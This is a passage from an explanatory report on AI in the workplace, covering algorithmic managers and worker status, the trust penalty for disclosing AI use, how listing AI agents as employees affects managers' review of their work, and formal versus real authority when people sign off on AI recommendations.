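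At the time, ClueBot caught about 70% of vandalism. That figure doesn't measure how often it undid good edits, which is what an honest editor would worry about. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 edits are vandalism and the bot catches 49 of them. If it also wrongly undoes 1% of the 930 good edits, or about 9, then roughly one in six of its reversals is a mistake. If developers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the share falls to about one in fifty. But a stricter rule for undoing edits would probably also let more vandalism through, so somebody has to decide how many editors may be wrongly accused in order to catch more vandalism. Accuracy figures can't settle that, and the people affected can reasonably argue about it.

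Thatcher concludes that workers will push back when bots have authority over them and that employers should let them. One case among volunteers is narrow evidence for this. Wikipedia's editors had a long tradition of arguing in public, could leave at no financial cost, and objected while the bot's powers were still under discussion. A warehouse worker whose scanner sets the pace has none of these advantages.

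Still, the case shows that an AI supervisor's authority comes from people. People wrote ClueBot's rules and could take its powers away. The same is true of more elaborate systems. *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans* (2025) found that even Uber's algorithms need inputs from many people to assign work to drivers. In principle, drivers can always appeal to someone, though they may not know who that is or have any way to reach them.

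### Pay, appeals and the order itself

Money seems to make people comply with an AI more easily than it makes them see the AI's authority as legitimate. The caption writers gave ChatGPT the longer texts they expected to earn a bonus, but wrote them with less care. Neither the caption experiment nor the Minecraft one varied how much people stood to lose, so employers can't conclude that higher stakes produce more obedience. The Minecraft results suggest that there is a limit to what workers will quietly accept, since the harsher AI made them feel less fairly treated and less motivated.

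The absence of protest is hard to interpret when people have no way to protest. Dong and colleagues switched off communication between workers and managers, and workers couldn't talk to one another. ClueBot's critics could object through a committee and a public forum. This difference fits the idea that people object to an AI's authority when objecting might work. But these critics were also volunteers with no wages to lose, so the two cases don't separate the effect of being able to appeal from the effect of pay.

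The chance to appeal might even make people more willing to comply. A rider who expects to get an unfair fine back can pay it without feeling that he has accepted it. This gives employers a reason to offer appeals, but it may also tempt them to offer ones that rarely succeed. Li and Bitterly found that riders trusted their joint AI and human management more when the human part was highly visible, for example when managers publicly stepped in after the AI had wrongly penalised someone. Visible help is useful to riders only if it also gets fines cancelled, and a company could hold the daily meetings without changing the penalties.

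An order's content matters most when it harms a third person, who usually has no part in the exchange. Jamie Williams could not appeal to CompNet and depended on the human resources officer to refuse. A head of department would probably comply, reluctantly, if budgeting software told her to cut travel by a tenth. If it told her to dismiss an assistant for being a single parent, the experiments by Lanz and colleagues suggest that she would resist somewhat more than if her boss had given the order, but they give little reason to count on her refusing.

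## How do AI managers and AI tools change a worker's standing?

A worker who gets an AI manager may lose status, the respect of others, and with it some influence over decisions. People listen more to those they consider competent. Suppose the finance manager expects travel to cost 100 and an analyst tells her it will cost 140. Based on the averages Bailey and colleagues found for advisers who sounded good or poor, she would revise her estimate to about 119 if she thought highly of the analyst and about 113 if she did not, even though the analyst has the same job and salary in both cases.

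AI could lower the analyst's standing if the company put software in charge of her, or if she used AI for her own work and her boss held it against her.

### Working under an algorithm

Jago and colleagues examined the first possibility in five studies and registered their predictions and sample sizes before collecting data. In the first study, 229 Americans who worked full-time answered four questions about the status their position gave them, such as how much people admired them for it. They then imagined that an "AI-based algorithm" had replaced their boss and answered the questions again. Their average rating fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale.

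That design makes a drop more likely, because people who answer the same questions twice can guess that the researchers expect a change. Some may also have expected to lose status under any new boss, including a human one.

In the second study, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, 203 adults without full-time jobs read about remote work in data management. Either a person or an algorithm would assign the tasks and recommend promotions and raises. Participants expected lower status under the algorithm and used slightly more negative language about working for one. Yet when the researchers offered to show them real job postings, 51% asked to see jobs with an algorithmic manager. Expecting lower status did not deter them from looking, but looking did not commit them to anything, and many people needed remote work at the time.

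The table shows the average status ratings in all five studies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Whose status they rated | Human manager | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | Their own, in their current job | 5.14 | 4.67 |
| Second | 203 | Their own, in a remote data job | 4.69 | 4.21 |
| Third | 203 | Their own, in a consulting job | 4.21 | 3.92 |
| Fourth | 802 | Their own, in a remote data job | 3.81 | 3.57 |
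| | | A colleague's, in the same job | 4.32 | 3.84 |
| Fifth | 202 | Their own, after doing a task | 3.63 | 3.17 |

Jago and colleagues suspected that people think algorithms can't handle unusual cases, and so infer that anyone managed by an algorithm must have a simple job. The third and fourth studies tested this explanation. In the third, participants imagined rating social media posts for a consulting firm that was replacing their boss with either a new person or a new algorithm. Because both groups faced a change of boss, the comparison was fairer than the first study's. Participants who got the algorithm thought others would consider their job less complex (3.84 versus 4.37). They also expected less status, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

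The fourth study asked participants for their own opinions instead of their guesses about what others would think, which matters because status depends on what others actually think. Participants gave less status to a colleague with an algorithmic manager than to one with a human manager, and rated the colleague's job as less complex (4.42 versus 5.01). They assumed that a colleague's job was more complex than their own would be only when the manager was human.

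In both studies, the ratings of complexity statistically accounted for much of the gap in status. But the researchers never varied how complex the job was, and they concede that in the third study, seeing the job as low in status could have led people to rate it as simple, rather than the reverse.

In the fifth study, people worked under a real algorithm. They thought up a name for a coffee shop in Los Angeles, and a program built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 criticised the name, asked for a better one and scored it out of 50. Everyone had this manager, but the researchers told half of the participants that it was a person. They made everyone wait 20 seconds for each comment so that a human manager would be believable.

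People who thought they had worked for an algorithm felt that the company gave them less status, by almost the same margin as they had predicted before starting. They also felt the company had treated them with less politeness, dignity and respect (4.95 versus 5.49), although both groups' comments came from the same program. Trust in the manager was clearly lower for the algorithm beforehand (3.99 versus 4.52), but the difference was no longer significant afterwards (4.33 versus 4.62). A good experience may therefore make people trust an AI manager more without making them feel more respected.

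This seems to conflict with the Minecraft experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which workers thought a rule-based AI manager was as fair as a human one. But a worker can accept an AI's rating as fair and still conclude that a company that respected her would have had a person rate her.

The effects are modest. In the coffee shop study, the difference in status was a third of a standard deviation. In a random pair of workers, one from each group, the worker who believed their manager was human would report higher status about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the manager made no difference. None of the five studies measured whether people listened less to a worker with an algorithmic manager, so that conclusion is an inference from experiments on advice.

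### Does managed by software still mean simple work?

GPT-3 is several generations old, and the coffee shop study predates ChatGPT, when few people knew what a language model could do. Participants in all five studies may have pictured an algorithm as something that hands out routine tasks. Jago and colleagues expect a smaller loss of status in obviously complex jobs, such as medicine or aerospace engineering, or when people hear that the algorithm is very sophisticated, but they tested neither case.

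If workers lose status only because people think software can't manage complex work, the loss should shrink as people see AI do such work. In an article from the Darden School of Business, Roshni Raveendhran, one of the researchers, suggests that companies explain why they use AI to manage people and stress that it is a tool for highly complex jobs too.

But more capable AI could also lower workers' status for a different reason. If an AI can tell an engineer what to do next and judge the result, people may suspect that it could do the engineering too. However hard her work is, they would then respect her less because she seems easy to replace. Human managers' time is also expensive, so a company that gives some staff a human manager and others only software shows whom it considers worth the expense, and colleagues may notice.

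Both ideas are conjectures. To test them, researchers could tell participants exactly how hard a job is, vary whether its manager is a person or an AI, and ask how replaceable the worker seems. If the loss of status disappears once people know the job is hard, Raveendhran's advice should work. If it remains, companies would need a different remedy, such as keeping a human manager alongside the AI.

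### Admitting to the use of AI

Workers have some control over who knows they use AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on what happens when people admit using it. Schilke says in Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* that trust in people who disclosed their AI use fell significantly in every experiment. The tasks ranged from communication and analytics to art, and the people who admitted using AI included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

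Admitting to AI use lowered trust, which Schilke and Reimann explain by legitimacy, meaning whether people think it is proper to use AI for the task. Openness usually makes a good impression, but *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, from the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2025), points out that norms about AI are still developing and that an admission can reveal something others consider inappropriate.

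Schilke and Reimann found that audiences trusted people less when they admitted using AI, however they worded the admission, whether or not the audience already knew, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among audiences who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when someone else exposed a person's use of AI than when the person admitted it.

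### When managers could check

Dolan (2026) reports in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* that Samuel Meyers, Roman Briker and Yochanan Bigman studied supervisors who had money at stake. The researchers first paid people to write a social media post and report how many minutes it took. Detection software classified each post as written by the worker, generated by a large language model, or copied from another person. Supervisors learned the classification but never saw the post, then chose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to check it.

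A supervisor earned $1.50 for relying on an honest report, $1.00 for checking the report, and nothing for relying on an exaggerated one. The worker earned $0.75 if the supervisor relied on an honest report and up to $1.50 if the supervisor relied on an exaggerated one.

The first study had 392 full-time managers with an average of 10.5 years of supervisory experience. They had an estimated 68% chance of relying on the report of someone who had written their own post, compared with 24% for someone who had used a language model and 11% for someone who had copied.

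The large change in behaviour, from 68% to 24%, could come from a smaller change in belief. If q is the chance that a report is honest, relying on it earns 1.50 × q on average, and checking earns 1.00. A manager who cares only about the money should rely on the report when q is above two thirds. Suppose most managers put the chance at about 70% for people who wrote their own posts and 60% for people who used AI. Most would then rely on the first group's reports and check the second's, even though the two estimates differ by only about 10 percentage points.

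Managers also had a particular reason to doubt these reports, since someone who generates a post with AI in one minute can claim to have spent twenty. The chance of exaggeration can't easily explain the whole result, because people who used AI also scored lower on standard questionnaires about trust, even after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional those people seemed.

The software in this game revealed workers' AI use; the workers did not disclose it themselves. This is closer to exposure than to disclosure, and Schilke and Reimann found that exposure reduces trust more. An employee who mentions ChatGPT when handing in a report may therefore lose less trust than these figures suggest.

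In later studies in the series, supervisors who used AI themselves were no more forgiving, and the importance of the task made no difference. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, adds that the last study took place outside the laboratory, with academic supervisors assessing their graduate students' real work. He also reports that trust fell even where the employer allowed AI.

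Only an explicit policy of encouraging AI made the penalty statistically insignificant. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that the penalty persists even in workplaces that encourage AI, which contradicts both Dolan and Blizovsky. Some penalty may well remain, since a small effect can fail to reach statistical significance. But Dolan and Blizovsky, whose accounts are more detailed, agree that encouragement helped.

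### Managers who write with AI

Bosses can also lose other people's respect by using AI. In *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 American professionals about an email that congratulated a team on reaching its goals. Each participant read one of eight versions of the scenario, which varied in whether the participant or their supervisor sent the email and in how much the AI contributed, from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt.

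People could find an email written mostly by AI acceptable and still think less of the supervisor who sent it. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of participants thought the supervisor was sincere when AI had done little of the writing, but only 40% to 52% did when it had done most of it. The share who considered the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) notes that people did not think emails with more AI were less effective, and most said they were comfortable with the practice.

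Participants mostly cited effort. Some called the supervisor lazy or thought they did not care enough to write a personal note. Others doubted the supervisor's competence because they expected a manager to be able to write a simple email. In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon says employees may even feel that such a manager "doesn't deserve the job in the first place".

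This suggests that leaders have good reason to worry about how AI makes them look. In the first study by Raveendhran and colleagues, 53% of managers gave the inability to show care as a reason not to let an AI assistant collect feedback from staff in their place. Cardon and Coman's results indicate that a manager can seem uncaring even when she sends the message herself.

Managers may not notice the problem, because people judged their own use of AI more kindly than a manager's. They rated themselves about the same whether the AI had helped a little or a lot. Cardon suggests that people assume they would check that an email reflected their own voice, but that their manager would not bother.

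Light use of AI can even help a manager's reputation. According to HR Dive, Cardon and Coman cite research showing that writing errors make the sender seem less competent and less trustworthy, and AI can remove those errors. The type of message probably matters too, since congratulations are supposed to be personal, while employees would presumably care less who drafted a routine notice about parking.

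The researchers told participants which parts of the email the AI had written or edited, so the study shows how people react when they know AI was used. It can't support the University of Florida's statement that employees can often detect AI-generated text. Cardon says participants in earlier research struggled to tell AI-generated text from human writing.

### Why it can pay to hide AI use

Many employers want their staff to use AI. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey report from SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, found that 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals reported pressure to use it. These employees have had the least time to build a reputation that could withstand a supervisor's doubts. They may disappoint their employer if they avoid AI and lose their supervisor's trust if they use it openly.

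Workers can also use AI and say nothing. In an essay published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe the choice between being open and accepting the backlash, or staying silent and risking a worse one later. Let d be the trust a worker loses by disclosing, e the larger amount she loses if she is exposed, and p the chance of exposure. She loses d for certain if she discloses and p × e on average if she stays silent, so she loses less by staying silent whenever p is below d ÷ e. For example, if she would lose twice as much trust from exposure as from disclosure, hiding her AI use loses her less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%.

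For a paragraph in an internal report, that chance is probably much lower. The incentive also grows as AI writing improves and becomes harder to detect. But many people disclose because they think it's right, even if it hurts them.

Secrecy also hurts the employer. If the finance manager doesn't know that her analyst used the AI, she can't tell the analyst which kinds of forecast it gets wrong. But disclosure can do harm too, if the manager then gives less weight to an accurate figure of 140 because it came from ChatGPT.

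An employer could make disclosure compulsory, and punishing people who hide their use of AI would make being found out worse for them. But Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclose are trusted less even when disclosure is compulsory, so honest employees would still be penalized. Explicit encouragement looks more promising because it seems to reduce the penalty for disclosing. If that penalty comes from a feeling that using AI is improper, an employer can address the cause by saying clearly that it wants people to use AI. Mere permission may leave supervisors free to think that a good employee would have done the work alone.

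### Will the penalty fade?

Schilke and Reimann say that it is unclear whether the penalty will last, and that disclosing AI use may seem less suspect as AI becomes more common and reliable. AI is becoming more common. Gallup found that 51% of leaders used it frequently in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17% in 2023. The penalty can also change with a workplace's norms, as the effect of an encouraging policy shows.

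However, in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, supervisors who used AI themselves were no more lenient, which suggests that familiarity alone does not remove the penalty. The reason may be the same one that leads people to excuse their own use of AI but not their manager's. A supervisor knows how carefully she checked her own AI-assisted report, but not how carefully her analyst did. Whether people consider the use of AI legitimate seems to matter more than familiarity, and people can still disapprove of a very common practice.

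Some companies are becoming less accepting of AI use. Tangermann describes the chief executive of a recruiting company who banned AI-generated messages from internal communication because employees sent her so many. Some of this distrust may be about quality. In SHRM's survey, 41% of workers said they used AI in their work, and 44% of those described their output as "AI slop", or low-quality AI content. If supervisors mark down AI work because much of it is careless, the penalty should fade when the work improves, regardless of how common AI is.

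No study has yet followed the penalty over time. Schilke and Reimann's experiments (2025) and those by Meyers and colleagues (2026) measured trust in different ways, so comparing them can't show a trend.

Cardon expects suspicion to grow as AI text becomes indistinguishable from human writing. Figures from the first study by Meyers and colleagues give a rough idea of who would lose. If 41% of workers used AI, nobody admitted it, and managers trusted everyone at the average rate, managers would rely on any given worker about 50% of the time (0.41 × 24% + 0.59 × 68%). Workers who used AI would gain 26 percentage points compared with being found out, while those who did all the work themselves would lose 18 because they couldn't easily prove it.

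## What happens to oversight when an AI is listed as an employee?

Some companies give their AI systems a name, a job title and a place on the organisational chart. An executive at a logistics company told researchers about one called Orion, which had a job description and performance targets. The executive called it "technically an equivalent peer on your team". Giving a system a job title may change how carefully people check its work, even though the software is the same.

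*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey and an experiment on this question. The survey covered 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources or finance at private companies. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents (software that takes on tasks or a role) on its organisational or workflow charts.

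These figures are shares of managers, not companies. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* gives the second figure as 23% of firms, but the survey can't show that, because large companies employ many managers and are more likely to list AI agents.

### Three stories about the same documents

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets.

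All managers in a field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they were told about who had drafted them. One group of 261 managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another 274 read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The other 278 read nearly the same description, but of a human employee called Alex.

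The stories differed in more than the job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with a tool they had only recently started using, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may well check a new tool more carefully than one used for six months, whatever their company calls it. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of name, reporting line, authorship and track record.

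### Measuring how well managers checked

A reviewer can fail by missing errors or by flagging things that are correct. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer flags. Wiles and colleagues combined them into a standard measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the finance manager's draft budgets contain 20 errors. She flags 12 figures, and 8 of them are wrong. Her precision is 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67, her recall is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40, and her F1 score is 0.50. If she flagged every figure, her recall would be perfect, but her very low precision would reduce her F1 score. The real managers did about as well. Those in the tool group averaged 0.71 for precision and 0.41 for recall, so they missed more than half of the errors.

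The researchers also asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents again. When managers could say yes without losing anything, 97% of the tool group did, so the researchers learned little from the answers. They then tied the request to reward tickets. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. A manager who cared only about tickets should therefore ask whenever she thinks she probably missed most of the errors. Under these terms, 46% of the tool group asked.

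Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system.

### No average effect, but a large one in some firms

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any of these main outcomes. The average F1 score fell by 0.3 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But results differed between managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts and those whose companies did not. The table gives the tool group's average and, in brackets, the change when managers read that ALEX-3 was an employee.

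| Outcome | All managers | Company does not list AI agents | Company lists AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 (0.00) | 0.49 (+0.02) | 0.44 (−0.07) |
| Asked for another review at a price | 46% (+2 points) | 45% (−3) | 50% (+22) |
| Accountability assigned to self | 59% (−1) | 62% (+1) | 51% (−9) |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% (+3) | 12% (+2) | 19% (+8) |

In companies that list AI agents as employees, managers who reviewed the AI employee's work scored about 16% lower, asked for another review 44% more often, and held themselves less accountable. These figures come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary, but the main ones have barely changed since. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about the newest version of the paper, Heil (2026) reports a 17% drop in errors detected and the same figures for review requests and accountability.

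Managers in the same companies who thought a person had written the drafts did not show the same effect. They scored slightly higher than the tool group and asked for less additional review, though these estimates are imprecise. So the effect doesn't seem to occur whenever a manager supervises someone else's work.

Managers also treated ALEX-3 differently from an ordinary subordinate in other ways. In the tool group, 43% favoured letting an assistant like theirs make at least some decisions alone. That share was 23 points higher for the human employee and 6 points higher for the AI employee, though the 6-point difference was not statistically significant. Managers were also more willing to coach the human employee than the tool, but not more willing to coach the AI employee. The title seems to have made some managers check less without making them think the AI should have more authority.

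### Did the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking?

Wiles thinks the managers who requested reviews were passing on a job they no longer considered theirs. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Insights@Questrom, which her business school publishes, calls the extra reviews unnecessary.

The March draft gives some reason to doubt that they were. Wiles and colleagues counted a manager's decision as correct if she asked for review after catching few errors, or didn't ask after catching most of them. In companies that list AI agents, presenting the AI as an employee raised the share of correct decisions from roughly 51% to 68%. Managers who had checked badly were right to ask for review, even if they should have checked better.

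A rough calculation shows how this could affect the final documents. In these companies, recall fell from 0.37 with the tool to 0.30 with the AI employee, while requests for review rose from 50% to 72%. Suppose a second reviewer catches a share r of the remaining errors, and managers are equally likely to request review however many errors they caught. Together, the two reviewers would catch 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × r of the errors with the tool and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × r with the AI employee. These are equal when r is about 0.37, the same share that first reviewers caught with the tool.

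If second reviewers are about as good as the first, the documents end up with about as many errors either way, and the company pays for more reviews. But the errors left after the first review are probably harder to find, so second reviewers may catch fewer of them. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second reviews, so nobody knows whether final quality fell.

### How far can the subgroup result be trusted?

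The estimated effects in companies that list AI agents are based on few people. If 23% of each group worked for such companies, the comparison is between about 60 managers who read about a tool and 63 who read about ALEX-3. Only 713 of the 813 managers have an F1 score, which leaves about 55 in each group for that outcome. The estimated effect on F1 was 8.4 points more negative in companies that list AI agents than in the rest, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. In samples this small, only large estimates are statistically significant, so significant results tend to be overestimates.

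The evidence for the three results also differs in strength. If there were no real difference between the two kinds of company, the chance of seeing a gap this large would be about 0.4% for review requests, 3% for F1, and 6% for the accountability managers assigned to themselves, based on the printed estimates and standard errors. Researchers who test three outcomes often require a chance below about 1.7% for each, to avoid being misled by luck, and only the result for review requests meets that threshold.

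It also matters whether the researchers planned to split the sample this way, because with enough possible splits, one will show an effect by chance. Bedard filed the trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), three days before the experiment began. It lists error detection, requests for review and several attitudes as outcomes, but doesn't mention organisational charts or explicitly refer to accountability. The full analysis plan is not public. According to Heil, the split by organisational chart was not the main one the researchers had preregistered. It is safest to treat the subgroup result as exploratory.

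There are also reasons to believe the subgroup result. The researchers asked about organisational charts before the experiment, so the stories could not have affected the answers. They also offer a plausible explanation for the split, that "AI employee" sounds like empty talk unless a person's own company uses the idea. The lack of an average effect doesn't contradict the subgroup result, because a drop of 7 points among 23% of managers would lower the overall average by only 1.6 points, too little for this experiment to detect.

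Even if the subgroup effect is real, listing AI agents may not cause it. The researchers assigned the stories at random, but companies chose whether to list AI agents. Managers at companies that listed them were more often below director level (43%, compared with 30% elsewhere) and more often worked for companies with more than 10,000 staff (31%, compared with 17%). Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, the technology industry or daily use of AI could explain the pattern, and none did. They did not report the same check for seniority, although junior managers may be more willing to pass doubtful work to someone else.

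Experience is another possible explanation. A manager whose company has run AI agents for a year may have learned that the agents' drafts are usually sound, and so check them less. Wiles suggests that managers assume their organisation would not assign them a bad AI employee.

Some managers may also have misreported whether their company lists AI agents. Those who said it did were more likely than other managers to say that it presents AI as a teammate (51% versus 24%), but also that it presents AI as a tool (76% versus 56%) and discourages the use of AI (18% versus 9%). These answers may conflict because a large company can send mixed messages, or because some people agree with most statements in a survey.

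A company could test whether listing an AI agent as an employee weakens oversight. It could introduce the same agent in all its departments, list it on the organization chart in a random half of them, and compare how many errors reach the final documents in the two groups.

### How the result spread

Many readers will know the finding as "18% fewer errors". *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which Kropp, Bedard and colleagues published in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026, is the source of that figure. The summary by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where several of the researchers work, presents it as a finding about managers in general and doesn't mention the subgroup or the lack of an average effect.

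O'Donnell (2026) wrote in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee. That figure is plausible for the subgroup, but it is wrong to apply it to everyone. In the subgroup, F1 fell by 16% and recall, the share of errors caught, fell by about 19%. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also didn't mention the subgroup. Korn Ferry reported that managers are 16% worse at spotting AI agents' mistakes and that "the same managers" were more diligent with humans, but each manager saw only one version of the story.

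Other articles were more careful. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, from the MIT research initiative where Wiles is a fellow, explains that the overall differences were not significant and that the large effects came from a subgroup. HCAMag likewise writes that the AI's title barely mattered for most managers.

Rogelberg also writes that people in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how AI would be used. In the March draft, the survey found only a correlation between such worries and how managers' real leaders talked about AI, and the experiment found no effect on worry about job security. The experiment also found that calling the AI an employee did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, but 89% of the tool group already wanted to, so there was little room for an increase.

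BCG has a commercial interest in this research because it advises companies on adopting AI. Three of the paper's four authors work at its research institute. Kropp and colleagues write on the institute's website that the challenge is how to integrate AI agents into workflows, not whether to adopt them, and companies hire consultants to help with that integration. Random assignment limits how much this interest could have affected the experiment's results. The interest could more easily affect which results reach the headlines, since "18% fewer errors" promotes workflow redesign better than an average effect near zero.

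### Who gets the blame, and who can answer for it

One manager told the researchers that when their company's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People who find an error in their own spreadsheet normally think they made the mistake, but if the spreadsheet has a name, they may start to think the spreadsheet made it.

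Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between who seems responsible and who can be held responsible. A company can discipline, retrain or dismiss a human employee, which gives that person a reason to be careful. It can switch Kevin off, but Kevin has no career to lose. Another manager said, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI".

In the subgroup, managers assigned about 27% of the accountability to the AI when it was listed as an employee and 19% when it was a tool. Managers at other companies assigned it 12%. The job title seems to widen a gap that already exists between the two groups.

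Some of this may come from the wording of the question. The researchers asked, "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?", and a manager could reasonably give the AI some points because it had written the errors, while still accepting that she must answer for them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between causing an error and answering for it.

It also doesn't show that managers checked less because they felt less accountable. They assigned accountability after reviewing the documents, so some who had checked carelessly may have blamed the AI to excuse themselves. Asking for another review can serve the same purpose. Heil quotes the researchers as saying it creates a record "that the manager did not sign off alone".

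Blaming the AI also draws attention away from people who could be held responsible for its errors. If ALEX-3 puts the wrong travel costs in a budget, the fault may lie with the vendor who built it, the executive who bought it or the analyst who gave it old data. Only the executive clearly fits one of the four main options in the researchers' question.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies give each agent a named human owner, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and ensure that extra reviews add to careful checking instead of replacing it. Their experiment did not test these remedies. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) adds that companies should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to make it meaningful. The managers in the experiment had 20 minutes for five documents and missed more than half of the errors,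 whoever they thought had written them. If the finance manager became ALEX-3's named owner, everyone would know whom to blame for a bad budget, but she would still need enough time to find the errors before signing.

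## Who really decides when a person signs off on an AI's recommendation?

A finance manager who signs every budget her software drafts has formal authority over all of them, but she may have examined only a few. How many she examines depends partly on how good the software is, because she gains little by checking drafts that are usually right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this with a superior and a human subordinate. In their model, the superior can keep the right to decide but lose control of most decisions, even if nobody makes a mistake.

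### Why it can be rational to rubber-stamp

In a simplified version of the model, a manager chooses among projects that look alike to her at first. The best one is worth 1 to her, and at least one would be so harmful that she won't pick at random. She can study the projects, and she learns which is best with probability E. Studying reduces her payoff by E² ÷ 2, so each further gain in certainty reduces it by more than the last.

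An adviser studies the same projects and has a proposal with probability e. The adviser's aims differ somewhat from the manager's, so the proposal is worth only a share a of the best project to her on average. If she has found the best project herself, she chooses it. If not, she accepts the proposal, because it is better than nothing and much safer than a guess. Her expected payoff is:

E + (1 − E) × e × a − E² ÷ 2

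Studying a little more replaces the adviser's contribution, worth ea on average, with the best project, worth 1. The gain from each extra unit of E is therefore 1 − ea, and the cost is E. She does best when the two are equal:

E = 1 − ea

The table shows what happens when a is 0.8 and the adviser improves from having a proposal half the time to having one 95% of the time.

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
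|---|---|---|
| Manager finds the best project herself | 60% | 24% |
| Manager accepts the adviser's proposal | 20% | 72% |
| Neither has an answer | 20% | 4% |
| Average value of the result | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Cost of the manager's studying | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The adviser's share of the decisions more than triples, although the manager's formal authority hasn't changed. Her payoff, after accounting for the effort of studying, rises from 0.58 to 0.79, so she would be wrong to keep studying as hard as before.

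But most of that gain is effort she saves, and her employer may care only about the decisions. Improving the adviser can even make those decisions worse. If e rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the average value of the result falls from 0.84 to 0.76, because the manager studies less and the adviser's improvement doesn't make up for it. The exact figures depend on how much effort studying is assumed to take, but any company that introduces mediocre software and assumes its managers will keep checking as before runs this risk.

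Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also shift real authority to subordinates. If studying a budget becomes twice as hard because the manager has twice as many, she halves E, and the better adviser's share of decisions rises from 72% to 84%. When a company buys good software and then gives each manager more budgets to approve, both changes weaken the manager's control.

### What the model leaves out

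The manager's effort depends on when she sees the proposal. In the version above, she and the adviser study at the same time, but the finance manager opens a finished draft and then decides whether to check it. Aghion and Tirole also consider this case. Once the manager has a proposal worth a, she compares it with the best project, so her best effort is 1 − a. If a is 0.8, she finds the best project herself 20% of the time, however often the adviser has something to propose.

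More capable software leads the person signing off to check each draft less carefully only if the drafts suit her better. For example, the share of drafts that don't suit her might fall from 20% to 5%. Software that only produces more drafts doesn't change how carefully she checks each one, but it still makes a larger share of all decisions.

The model also assumes that she knows a. If the drafts are worth 0.6 but she believes they are worth 0.8, she will study half as much as she should (0.2 instead of 0.4). She may never find out, because she sees fewer errors when she checks less.

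In the model, the manager either knows the best project or knows nothing, so she never moves partway towards a proposal as people do in judge-adviser experiments. The proposal also doesn't influence how she investigates, while a real manager who has just read a proposal of 140 may look for reasons to believe it. Her skill also stays constant in the model. If a real manager gets worse at building budgets because she rarely does it, investigating will take her more effort each year, and she will do less of it.

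Even when the finance manager is uninformed, her signature gives her some leverage. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides information that rules out the worst option. This works only if the superior can verify the information. The finance manager could demand the invoices behind a travel figure, for example, but a language model's fluent explanation of the figure may be no easier to verify than the figure itself.

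### Should the firm let the AI decide?

A human subordinate works less hard when he expects his boss to overrule him. Suppose an analyst gains 1 if his preferred project is approved and finds effort as burdensome as his manager does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, his best effort is then 1 − E, where E is the probability that the manager finds her own answer. He puts in 0.4 if E is 60% and 0.76 if E is 24%. A firm may therefore gain by giving a subordinate formal authority, because he has more reason to learn when nobody can overrule him.

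Being overruled by a manager can discourage people, and this reason for delegating still applies to those who work alongside an AI, though not to the AI itself. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a firm that can give a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice may fit the firm's aims better, but the firm also needs to motivate the person to learn about the options.

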